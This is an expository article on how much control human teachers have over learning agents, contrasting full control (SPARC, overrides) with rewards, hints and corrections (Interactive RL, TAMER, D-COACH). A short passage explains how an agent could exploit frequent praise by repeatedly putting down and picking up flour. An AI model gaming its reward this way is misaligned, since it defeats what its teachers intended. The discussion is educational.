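# Full teacher control or partial guidance in interactive machine learning

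## What a teacher can control while an agent learns

In interactive machine learning, a person watches a program during its training, responds to what it does, and sees it change. Some of these programs classify images or documents. Others, such as robots and characters in simulated worlds, take actions, and researchers call them agents. The person who trains an agent while it acts is its teacher. Designers differ on how much power the teacher should have. Some let the teacher stop or replace any action before it takes effect, while others let the teacher only reward, hint or advise, and leave the choice of action to the agent.

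Suppose a household robot is learning to load a dishwasher while its owner watches, and it is about to put a wine glass in the bottom rack, among the pans. The owner could wait until the glass breaks and then press a button marked "bad". The owner could also point at the top rack, stop the arm, or take the controls and place the glass. Only some of these responses keep the glass from breaking, and each gives the robot something different to learn from.

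### Learning from reward

Many of these methods build on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state* (glass in the gripper, top rack half empty), and picks an *action* (put the glass in the top rack). Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The agent then receives a *reward*, a single number, and arrives in a new state. It tries to maximize total reward over the long run, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to more reward later. To find out which actions are good, the agent has to try some that it has no reason yet to prefer, which can mean breaking glasses in a real kitchen. This process is called *exploration*.

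Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step the agent revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest table entry for the new state over all the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

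Suppose the entry for putting the glass in the top rack is 2.0. The robot takes this action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state whose highest entry is 4.0. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6, which is 2.6 above the old entry. With α = 0.5, the entry rises by half that gap, to 3.3.

This update uses the highest entry for the new state, even if the robot then explores and takes a worse action. Q-learning is therefore an *off-policy* method, because the agent learns the value of one policy (always take the highest entry) while it follows another. An *on-policy* method learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the entry for the action the agent takes next. If that action were exploratory and had an entry of 1.0, the new estimate would be 1.9, and the entry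 being updated would fall from 2.0 to 1.95.

A textbook grid world with a cliff shows the difference. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and it acts at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its agent occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

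Off-policy methods suit teaching because the update needs only s, a, r and s′, so it works just as well when someone other than the agent chose the action. But the proof that Q-learning converges to the right values assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a watchful teacher is there to stop it from trying some of them.

### From grading to driving

A teacher's possible responses to the wine glass fall into a rough order, from least control to most.

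| The teacher | With the wine glass | What settles the action |
|---|---|---|
| grades | presses "bad" after the glass breaks | the agent's policy |
| hints | points at the top rack | the policy, within a narrower choice |
| advises | recommends the left corner of the top rack | the policy, which may ignore the advice |
| vetoes | stops the arm before the gripper opens | the teacher, usually with a safe substitute |
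| replaces | selects "top rack" in place of "bottom rack" | the teacher, for one step |
| drives | steers the arm until the glass is in place | the teacher, for several steps |

Grading is *evaluative feedback*, and a hint that narrows the next choice is *guidance*. A veto or a replacement is an *override*, and an override in which the teacher controls the agent for several steps is a *takeover*. A teacher who can force or veto any action before it takes effect has *full control*.

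Once overrides are possible, the *proposed action*, which the agent's policy chose, can differ from the *executed action*, which the robot carried out. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small program between the agent and its environment. The program can leave the agent in control by passing on whatever it proposes, or give the human control by passing on the human's choice instead. A third version checks each proposal and blocks those the human has ruled out. The agent need not be able to detect the program. In the third version, a blocked move leaves the agent in the same state with a large penalty, and it cannot tell from its observations whether the environment or a person was responsible.

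A teacher with full control may hardly ever use it. *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compares this kind of control to predictive text on a phone, where the software suggests words and the user decides which to accept. Someone who accepts nineteen suggestions out of twenty has as much control over the message as someone who types every letter. In their own method, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), the robot likewise announces each action, and the teacher lets it pass or replaces it. At the other extreme is the "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person operates the robot throughout. Senft, Baxter and colleagues point out in *SPARC* that this typically demands a great deal of effort and attention, and they proposed their method to reduce that load.

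How much control a teacher has is separate from how much information the teacher gives. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) sorts feedback by its content. Feedback can evaluate what the agent did or show how to do the task, and either kind can be absolute ("top rack") or relative ("a bit further left"). Relative feedback takes less mental effort to give but carries less information, so the agent may need more of it. Some of the systems surveyed carry out a teacher's corrections immediately, while others only record them for later training. With a system that only records corrections, the owner of the dishwasher could name the right rack every time and the robot might still put the glass in with the pans.

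In a *human-gated* system, the person decides when to take over, while in a *robot-gated* system, the machine decides when it needs help and hands over control. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, notes that designers adopt robot gating because continuous human monitoring is expensive. A robot-gated system does not give the person full control unless they can also step in unasked, since the machine may fail to ask for help when the person would have objected. In both designs, the takeovers can also serve as training data.

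### The argument for full control

An explicit case for giving teachers this power appeared in a position paper of 2018. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *From Evaluating to Teaching*, use the term "human control" for a teacher's power to make sure that the robot does what the teacher wants it to do. The teacher must be able to select actions for the robot and to keep its wrong actions from doing harm. Otherwise the robot may act by itself. Depending on the method and the setting, its proposals might go ahead at once, after a short delay, or only once the teacher approves. (Only the last two leave time for a veto.)

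Their running example is a robot that one teacher trained to support children in an educational task, over 25 sessions and about an hour and a half of teaching. They expect four gains from this kind of control.

One benefit of teacher control is safety. A robot begins learning with a poor policy, and a teacher who can block its mistakes makes it possible to train it among people whom those mistakes would hurt. This is close to true by definition if the teacher notices each mistake in time and judges it correctly, but evidence is needed that teachers can do so.

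They also expect faster learning, because the teacher leads the agent straight to good actions, keeps it out of irrelevant situations, and can add explanations. In the classroom, the teacher marked which features of the situation had prompted each choice, so the algorithm could learn more from each example.

The team uses "generalisation" to mean that a designer could give a robot a broad description of the world and a long list of possible actions, and let the teacher narrow these down to the task at hand. The classroom robot had a 210-dimensional state and 655 possible actions. It learned its one task, but the team did not try others, so this gain remains a conjecture.

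Finally, trust should grow as the teacher watches the proposals and learns what the robot will do. The evidence comes from one teacher, who noted during the study that she needed to trust the robot more and said afterwards that she had begun to in the last sessions, though never fully.

They acknowledge that full teacher control has substantial drawbacks. The interface has to show the robot's planned action early enough for the teacher to judge it, and make every alternative available. Nobody can scan 655 buttons, so the team inferred the teacher's intended action from how the teacher moved items on a screen. A car that detects an obstacle may not be able to wait for approval before it brakes, and needless emergency braking is also dangerous. Human teaching is slow too. At one example a second, a million examples take more than 250 hours. The teacher's errors also pass into the policy. The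 classroom teacher reported making a few and had a button to delete the faulty examples, but the robot could not make amends to the child, for instance by apologising, because the designers had assumed that the teacher would always be right.

Senft and colleagues conclude that the gains outweigh these limitations "dramatically" compared with autonomous learning, learning from demonstrations, or grading the robot after the fact. Their example, a classroom study, compared a supervised robot with an autonomous one that used the learned policy and a passive one that gave no support. None of the three learned from a teacher's rewards. The study can therefore show that a teacher with full control succeeds, but not that a teacher without it would have done worse. Both the gains and the limitations are hypotheses, and testing them takes at least four measures.

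### Four measures

*Teaching time* is how long the teacher spends before declaring the agent ready or running out of time. In the 2017 experiment by Senft and colleagues, participants ended each training session when they liked, up to 25 minutes. On its own, a short teaching time can mean either that the teacher succeeded or that they gave up.

*Autonomous performance* is how well the agent does with the teacher's input switched off. The same experiment ended each session with a test run in which the software ignored the participant's commands. Without such a test, full control can make the agent look better than it is, because a teacher who replaces every bad proposal produces a perfect dishwasher load whether or not the robot has learned anything.

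*Workload* is the cost of the teaching to the teacher. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the American space agency's Ames Research Center. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from sixteen experiments, and the finished questionnaire has six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and looking the task took
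- physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and the like
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- performance: how successful the person felt
- effort: how hard the person had to work
- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt

Each rating runs from 0 to 100. Five scales go from low to high, and performance goes from good to poor, so a higher number always means a heavier load. The person also picks, from each of the fifteen pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of weight times rating, divided by 15.

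Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings, a shortcut called Raw TLX. The 2017 experiment used this shortcut, which can change the result considerably. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had seven people complete the full version after a chart-reading task. The plain average was 51.81 and the weighted average was 65.29, because these people had given most weight to mental and temporal demand. Seven people are too few to prove much, and the evidence from other studies is also mixed. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two versions. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in the rest.

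NASA describes its Task Load Index as the gold standard for subjective workload. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction research, is less favourable. It reports that the scale's development met 5 of 13 criteria, with no reliability figure and no statistical test of how the items group together. There is also no agreed score above which workload is too high. The index is safest for comparing two ways of teaching within one experiment, and weak for comparing scores across experiments.

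Hart also warns that performance may not reflect workload. People may do well at a hard task only under unacceptable strain, and a vigilance task that looks undemanding can produce a very high workload because it is boring. A teacher who has full control but rarely needs to use it is doing something close to a vigilance task, so a low number of overrides does not prove that the workload is light.

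The last measure is the *match between controlled and learned behaviour*, or whether the agent does by itself what it did under the teacher's control. The simplest check counts how often the robot performs each kind of action in the two conditions, as the classroom study did. These counts can agree even when the behaviour differs, since a tutoring robot that congratulates children ten times an hour at random has the same count as one that congratulates them ten times an hour for right answers. A stricter check compares proposed and executed actions state by state. Any system of full control can record the share of proposals that the teacher overrides with almost no extra work. A falling share suggests that the policy is approaching the teacher's, though it can also mean that the teacher has stopped paying attention.

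## Teaching by reward, hint and advice

A teacher who cannot override an agent can still grade its actions, hint at what to do next, or tell it afterwards how it should have acted. Interactive Reinforcement Learning, a method that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relies on grades and hints. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) describes a test of the method on a simulated robot called Sophie that had to learn to bake a cake. The fullest account of the system is Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006).

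### Grading a robot cook

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. Sophie can walk left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and can hold only one thing at a time. To bake the cake, Sophie has to combine flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a reward of −1, end the attempt and return everything to the shelf. Each other step that doesn't reach the goal brings a reward of −0.04, which favours shorter sequences.

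Sophie learns by Q-learning, with a step size of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. At each step the program picks an action at random, favoring actions with higher table entries. It animates the action and pauses briefly. During the pause the teacher can drag the mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one, between −1 and 1. The program adds this reward to the task's own reward and updates the entry for the action Sophie just took.

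In the first experiment, Thomaz asked 18 people to train Sophie with rewards alone and said they could not tell Sophie what to do. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The software logged the object, but the learning algorithm did not use it and applied every reward to the last action.

Many participants gave instructions anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf. No good recipe leaves either there, so the reward could only mean "pick this up next". Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

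Q-learning cannot credit such a reward to the action the teacher means. If Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf and the teacher sends +1 to the bowl, the program credits the reward to putting down the spoon. With a step size of 0.3, the reward by itself adds 0.3 to the entry for that action and nothing to the entry for picking up the bowl.

On average, 69.8% of participants' rewards were positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still acting badly. Thomaz suggests that they were encouraging Sophie as they would a human pupil. Frequent praise can teach the wrong behaviour to an algorithm that maximises total reward. If a teacher gave +0.5 every time Sophie picked up the flour, the algorithm could increase its total reward by putting the flour down and picking it up again, because the two steps together carry a penalty of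 only 0.08.

Participants gave more feedback as training went on, though Thomaz had expected them to tire of it. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the session. Several said they had come to see that their rewards were helping. Participants also worked out that attaching a reward to an object made no difference, and many stopped doing it. Teachers adapt to what the agent responds to, so an experiment on a teaching method also tests how easily people can work out what the method does with their input.

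### Hints, gaze and undo

Because people wanted to direct Sophie's next action, Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate control for it. In the revised game, the teacher sends rewards with the left mouse button and guidance with the right. Before each action, the program waits for a right-click on an object. If one comes, it chooses at random among the available actions that involve that object. Otherwise it uses the table to choose, as before.

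This hint can be almost as strong as an order. When Sophie is at the shelf with empty hands, a click on the flour leaves only one possible action, picking it up. But walking involves no object, so the teacher cannot send Sophie to the table. A click also cannot stop Sophie from putting the eggs in the oven if Sophie is already standing there with them and nothing else is within reach.

An expert first trained 20 agents under a strict protocol, to estimate the best that guidance could do, and non-experts then trained Sophie with or without it. Guidance helped in both cases. Thomaz reports that agents with guidance needed fewer actions and fewer attempts to learn the task, failed less often, and wasted less time in irrelevant states. The comparison is between rewards alone and rewards with hints, so it shows the value of adding some control over the next action. (Senft and colleagues later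 compared this method with SPARC in the same kitchen.)

Guidance is most useful when the agent rates several actions about equally, but a teacher cannot see when this happens. Thomaz therefore used Sophie's gaze to show it. Before acting, the program finds every action whose table entry is close to the highest one, and Sophie looks for one second at the object involved in each. The teacher can tell from the number of glances how many actions are close to the best, and a single glance means that the choice is nearly settled.

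More than 75 people played an online version, and the analysis compared those who had guidance alone with those who also saw the gaze. The share of guidance that arrived when Sophie had three or more closely ranked options was 36% without gaze and 48% with it. The share that arrived when Sophie had three options or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (Choices among exactly three options count in both groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) Both shifts were statistically significant, and Thomaz concludes that gaze leads people to help when help is needed. Another possible reason is that each glance takes a second, which gave people more time to click when Sophie was uncertain. In the version without gaze, the wait was always the same. The comparison also measures when people gave guidance, and better timing does not necessarily mean that Sophie learned faster.

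A second experiment used Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face and a body with 65 degrees of freedom. Volunteers taught it the names of three buttons by pointing and speaking, then had it switch them all on. For half of them, Leonardo followed their pointing with its gaze, nodded, and shrugged when it had not understood. For the other half, it showed its state only when asked. Among the 18 people whose sessions Thomaz analysed, the task took an average of 105 seconds with the expressive behaviour and 176 without it, a difference just short of significance. In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds. People who saw Leonardo look at the wrong button could correct the mistake at once, while the others discovered it only when the robot pressed something. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only nine people and was then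 divided by number of errors.

Thomaz also changed what a negative reward does. A teacher who says "bad" usually wants the mistake corrected as well as avoided next time. In the *undo* version of the game, any reward below −0.25 still lowers the table entry, but Sophie then reverses its last action if possible. It can walk back, put down what it picked up, or pick up what it put down, but it can't undo using one object on another. If Sophie has carried the eggs to the oven and the teacher sends −0.5, Sophie walks away from the oven, whereas in the ordinary version it might put the eggs in.

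Ninety-seven people trained one version or the other online.

| Average per training session | Ordinary version | Undo version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% |
| failures before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.87 | 40% |
| actions before the first cake | 208.86 | 164.93 | 21% |
| different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 13% |
| total actions | 255.68 | 224.2 | 12% |

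All the differences except the last were significant. Undo gives the teacher some of the benefit of a veto, though it cannot stop an action before it happens. It works because this kitchen has few irreversible steps. The five measures show that Sophie reached the first cake more safely and quickly, but none of them measures how well Sophie bakes alone.

### TAMER: a model of the teacher's judgement

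Interactive Reinforcement Learning adds the teacher's reward to the task's reward and maximises the total. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin thought the two signals were too different to add together. In chess, a typical reward function gives a program 0 for every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This reward is correct by definition, but it gives the program very little information about any single move. A person watching has an idea of where a move will lead and can call it good or bad within a second or so, but may be wrong, bored or too easily pleased.

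On this view, a human reward is an opinion about an action's long-term consequences. It resembles an entry in the Q table more than it resembles the reward r that Q-learning uses to compute the entry. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method built on this idea, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), its prediction of how the teacher would grade action a in state s. Each press of a "good" or "bad" button labels a recent state and action, and an ordinary supervised-learning algorithm fits Ĥ to the labels. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

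a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

The formula has no discount factor and no term for the next state, because the teacher has supposedly already taken the future into account. A dishwasher robot that receives +1 for putting a wine glass in the top rack and −1 for putting it in the bottom rack can choose correctly the next time it holds one. With a suitable model, it will also choose correctly for similar glasses. When the agent acts more than about once a second, the teacher cannot grade every step, so the program spreads each response over the last few steps.

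The approach draws partly on animal training. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone (2010) use "shaping" in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's sense, where the trainer rewards each closer approximation to the desired behaviour.

Early tests of TAMER used Tetris and *mountain car*, a standard simulated problem in which a car in a valley must drive back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. The agent observes the car's position and speed, can push in either direction or coast, and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top. Agents that people had trained with TAMER performed far better in the first sessions than agents that learned from the task's reward, but many of the reward-trained agents overtook them with more practice. The teacher's standards limited the TAMER agents, which had no other source of information about the task.

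### Influencing the choice or changing the reward

Knox and Stone wanted both fast early learning and better final performance. They had a person train a TAMER agent, then used the finished model Ĥ to help a second agent learn from the task's reward. The second agent used Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that also updates the entries for recent steps. Four of the eight ways to combine the model with reward learning are worth describing. The number β controls how much influence the model has.

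| Technique | What the agent does with the model | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| reward shaping | adds the predicted grade to the task's reward | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | adds it to the Q value, both to choose and to learn | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| action biasing | adds it to the Q value only to choose an action | the same sum, left out of the update |
| control sharing | sometimes takes the action the model favours | with probability β, take argmax Ĥ(s, a) |

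Suppose the robot's Q values are 3 for the bottom rack and 2 for the top, while the teacher's model predicts −1 and +1. With β = 1, action biasing compares 3 − 1 = 2 with 2 + 1 = 3 and chooses the top rack. The robot then updates its Q value using only the task's reward, so the teacher's model affects which action the robot tries but isn't counted as reward. Under reward shaping, the robot treats the +1 for the top rack as part of the task's reward. Later updates carry it into the Q values for earlier states, and the robot has to unlearn it if the teacher was mistaken.

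The 2010 experiment tested the techniques on mountain car with models from two of 19 human teachers, one typical and one the best. Each run lasted 500 attempts. For action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, the model's influence shrank by 2% after every attempt, so it had halved after about 34. Action biasing collected the most reward over the whole run with both models, and control sharing came second. They were the only techniques to collect more than the best teacher's TAMER agent did by itself. Most of the combinations that beat Sarsa(λ) at the end of 500 attempts still beat it when Knox and Stone gave Sarsa(λ) 1,000.

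The starting Q values made a large difference. Designers often set them all higher than their true values to encourage exploration, and in mountain car even 0 is too high because every step loses a point. Any action the agent tries then looks worse than the actions it has not tried. When the teacher's model steers the agent to a good action, that action's Q value falls first, and the agent drifts towards actions the teacher disliked. Almost all the combinations worked better when the values started at about −120.

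In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the test and added a second problem, *cart pole*, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compared each technique with TAMER alone and Sarsa(λ) alone, both over the whole run and at the end of it. Action biasing and control sharing won all four comparisons on both problems. Reward shaping, even at its best setting, made no significant difference on cart pole. Q augmentation, which affects both the choice of action and the update, performed better than reward shaping but worse than the other two. Action biasing and control sharing also worked across a wider range of β, which helps anyone who cannot try many values first.

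This is good evidence that a teacher's judgement helps more when it guides the choice of action than when it shapes the reward. However, the evidence comes from two small simulated problems, one using models trained by two people and the other using a model trained by one of the researchers. Control sharing also gives the teacher much less than full control. Like an override, it replaces the agent's choice, but the replacement comes from a model of past feedback, so the teacher cannot use it to stop a particular action.

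In these experiments the teaching ended before the task learning began. The 2012 paper also tried a version in which the teacher can step in at any time, so the agent needs to know where it should listen. It keeps a set of traces e, one for each feature of the situation, that rise towards 1 while the teacher is training and fade afterwards. When the agent meets a situation with features f, it computes

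β = c (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

where c is a constant and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features. If two features are active at 0.8 and 0.2, and their traces are 1.0 and 0.5, the fraction comes to 0.9. With c = 1, the value used for control sharing on cart pole, the agent follows the teacher's model nine times out of ten. In a region the teacher has not visited lately, it mostly follows its own policy. Both techniques did better than Sarsa(λ) alone, and agents seemed to benefit from having practised by themselves before the teacher arrived. But each condition had only three runs, too few for a statistical test, and one of the two researchers did all the teaching.

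*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, treats a grade as direct evidence about whether an action is right, rather than using it to predict reward. If a teacher is right 80% of the time and the agent starts at even odds, one "good" raises the probability that the action is right to 80%. By Bayes' rule, two independent "goods" raise it to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, and a "bad" cancels a "good". The agent can then weigh this probability against what it has learned from the task. The researchers found the method robust to infrequent and inconsistent feedback, which a busy teacher is likely to give.

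### Naming an action instead of grading it

An agent that receives a grade still has to find the right action by itself. If it is choosing between two levels of a rack, it can infer from "bad" that it should have chosen the other level. But an agent steering a car can turn the wheel by any amount, and it can't infer even the right direction from "bad".

COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) relies on relative feedback, which is easier to give than an exact steering angle. For each dimension of the action, such as steering or speed, the teacher indicates "more", "less" or nothing, which the program codes as h = 1, −1 or 0. It multiplies h by a fixed amount e and trains the policy towards the result:

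target action = action taken + h × e

If positive numbers mean right, the car steered at 0.2 and e is 0.1, pressing the right-hand key sets the target for that situation to 0.3. The car has already steered at 0.2, so the correction affects only its later steering. It gives the teacher much more control over the policy than a grade would, but like a grade, it can't prevent the current mistake.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, extended the method to neural networks that learn from camera images and called it D-COACH. The network stores the teacher's key-press corrections and trains on them repeatedly. At the same time, it learns to compress and reconstruct the images, which helps it work out what matters in them. In a simulated racing game, removing this second task cut performance after 20 minutes by more than half.

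Ten people aged 20 to 27 then used arrow keys to teach agents to drive in the racing game and in a simulation of a small wheeled robot, with a limit of 20 minutes. They needed about 45% less time in the game and over 80% less with the simulated robot than with an earlier version of D-COACH. Most of this saving came from dropping a stage in which the teacher had to record demonstrations before giving corrections. Once corrections began, agents trained with the two versions improved at nearly the same rate. In separate trials, an experienced teacher trained the physical robot to drive in six minutes, and a robot arm learned to push or follow an object within 20 minutes.

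The gap between D-COACH and learning from reward was much wider. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm made no noticeable progress on either driving task in 20 minutes, while D-COACH learned both. In this comparison, a previously trained policy supplied the corrections in place of a person, and a programmed formula supplied the rewards. The comparison therefore shows how informative corrections are, but not whether people prefer correcting to grading or which they do more accurately. The study measured teaching time and driving performance, but the ten teachers were not asked about their workload or experience.

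Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, began from the possibility that people grade badly because nobody has taught them how. Their 20 novices used a slider to reward eight moves of a robot arm that had to reach a target. The moves were fixed in advance, so people did not watch the robot learn as they would in interactive teaching. The correct reward was

−0.01 × (d² + m²)

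where d is the arm's distance from the target and m the length of its move, both in millimetres. A 30 mm move from 50 mm away earns −34, whether it goes towards the target or away from it. The robot nevertheless learns to approach, because its algorithm adds up rewards over time and a move in the right direction makes the later distances smaller. A person who judges moves by where they lead, as TAMER assumes people do, would give the wrong numbers here.

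Half of the novices practised with the correct reward displayed next to their own. The errors in their rewards on the original task fell by 83%, and the path error of the robot they taught fell by 89%. The other half practised without this help and did not improve. The guided group's rewards also had 64% less error on a new task, reaching a line instead of a point. The robot's path error was 70% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

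Ten more people demonstrated the right moves instead of rewarding moves. Robots that learned from them did better on short runs, up to about 2.8 seconds when reaching for the point and 0.7 seconds for the line. On longer runs, of up to four seconds, the robots taught by reward did better. The robots taught by demonstration used an algorithm that copied moves, while those taught by reward used one that planned for long-term reward, and this difference may explain the result as well as the difference in teaching does. The result still counts against the idea that naming the action is always better. A demonstration specifies the next move, but small errors in a copied policy can add up over a longer run.

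### Where partial control has an advantage

According to Celemin and colleagues, one of the main attractions of interactive teaching is that people who demonstrate a task poorly can still train a good policy for it. Many people, for example, can recognise a good tennis serve without being able to hit one. Grades and relative corrections also help when the robot's body differs from the teacher's. A teacher who doesn't know which joint angles would bring a gripper to a cup can easily see that it has stopped too far to the left. To supply replacement actions, the teacher would need to know those angles or have an interface that translates for them.

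The interface can be very simple. TAMER needs two buttons, and a person can teach a car with D-COACH using the arrow keys. By contrast, the teacher of the classroom robot had 655 actions to choose from. An agent that learns from grades also doesn't have to announce each action and wait for objections. Sophie pauses, but sending a reward does not hold up the game. These savings are partly in design effort, and they don't necessarily make it easy to teach well, as the untrained novices found with their single slider.

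Partial control also leaves the agent free to discover something the teacher did not know. In Knox and Stone's combined methods, the teacher's model influences the agent's early choices and this influence then fades, while the task's reward alone defines success. A teacher with full control could also step back, but would have to decide when.

The drawback is that the teacher can respond to mistakes only after they happen. Even with the undo response, Sophie ruined more than four cakes in an average training session. In a simulated kitchen, recovering from such a mistake takes a few seconds and some patience.

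## Full control against reward and guidance in a simulated kitchen

Senft and colleagues rebuilt Sophie's kitchen to find out whether people teach better when they can stop a mistake before it happens. In their 2017 experiment, 40 people trained Sophie with SPARC, which gives the teacher full control, and with Interactive Reinforcement Learning, which includes guidance, gaze and undo. SPARC did better on every measure, often by a wide margin. It is hard to tell how much of that lead came from control, because the two systems also differed in how Sophie earned rewards, what it showed the teacher and which actions the teacher could point to.

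### Two seconds to object

At each step of a SPARC session, the program selects the action with the highest value in its table for the current state. Sophie then looks at the object or place involved in that action, and the teacher has two seconds to respond. If the teacher right-clicks on something else, Sophie performs the action for that click. If the teacher does nothing, Sophie performs the proposed action. The clicks resemble the guidance in the original game, but they also work on the shelf, the table and the oven. A teacher can therefore control where Sophie goes and, if necessary, direct every step of the recipe.

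The teacher gives no grades. Instead, the program credits 0.25 to an action the teacher lets pass and 0.5 to an action the teacher commands. When a command replaces a proposal, the program gives the proposal no credit and leaves its entry unchanged. In a 2016 report on the experiment's first sessions, Senft and colleagues justified this scheme by saying that a teacher who can stop any action has in effect approved every action that goes ahead.

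The learning rule is Q-learning with one symbol changed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum now covers the entries for s, the state Sophie acted in, instead of those for s′, the state it reached. The researchers print the ordinary rule in a footnote for comparison, so the change is deliberate. Under the ordinary rule, the reward for a finished cake raises the entry for putting the tray in the oven, and over later attempts the increase spreads back to earlier steps such as stirring and pouring the batter. The changed rule prevents this spread. The researchers wanted to be sure that whatever Sophie learned came from the teacher, and they expected ordinary Q-learning would have given better results.

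A few updates show how the rule behaves. Assume a step size of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75, the values in the original game, and a table that starts at 0. Sophie stands at the shelf with empty hands and looks at the spoon. The teacher clicks on the bowl, so Sophie picks up the bowl, and the entry for that action becomes

0 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.15

The entry for the spoon is still 0. On the next attempt the bowl has the highest entry, so Sophie looks at the bowl. The teacher lets this pass, and the entry becomes

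0.15 + 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 − 0.15) ≈ 0.214

One command was enough to change what Sophie proposed in that state, but it taught Sophie nothing about any other state. The shortest recipe has 28 actions, and the teacher must approve each one at least once. The table now records how often and how firmly the teacher has approved an action, instead of estimating how much reward will follow it. This makes it more like TAMER's model of the teacher's judgement than an ordinary Q table.

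### Forty people, six sessions each

The participants were students and other local people, with an average age of 25.6 and little knowledge of machine learning. They all received the recipe on an information sheet, so the experiment tested whether people could teach a recipe they already knew. Half used Interactive Reinforcement Learning for three sessions and then SPARC for three, and the other half used the systems in the reverse order.

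Each session began with an untrained Sophie and ended with one test run without the teacher's input. The score was how many of six steps Sophie completed in this run, from putting the bowl on the table to putting the tray in the oven. One of the researchers also trained Sophie five times with each system, following the best possible strategy.

| | Participants, Interactive Reinforcement Learning | Participants, SPARC | Expert, Interactive Reinforcement Learning | Expert, SPARC |
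|---|---|---|---|---|
| steps completed alone | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| teaching time in minutes | 16.3 | 8.97 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| failed attempts while teaching | 9 | 3 | 3.2 | 0 |

The participants' figures are medians from the first session, and the expert's are averages. All three differences between the participants' groups were significant.

Most scores were either 0 or 6. Only five of the 40 participants (12.5%) taught the full recipe with Interactive Reinforcement Learning. With SPARC, the 40 participants had three sessions each, and 79 of those 120 sessions succeeded. In about a third of the SPARC sessions, Sophie could not bake the cake alone, although the teacher could have commanded her to bake it perfectly. Some habits that Senft and colleagues observed may explain these failures. People clicked on objects two actions away, as if Sophie could plan a route to them. When Sophie got stuck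 in a cycle, they often repeated the same action instead of trying another.

The strongest argument for control is that it reduces failures during teaching. By the third SPARC session, the median number of failed attempts was 0 in both groups. With Interactive Reinforcement Learning, the expert rewarded the right actions and gave the right hints, but Sophie still ruined about three cakes per session, because a hint cannot stop an action or send Sophie to another part of the kitchen. The expert ruined none with SPARC, a difference that inexperience or careless grading cannot explain.

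The evidence that SPARC required fewer inputs is weaker. In the first session, the median participant gave 141 commands with SPARC and 248 rewards and hints with the other system. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant in only two of the six sessions. Even 141 commands is five times as many as one pass through the recipe requires.

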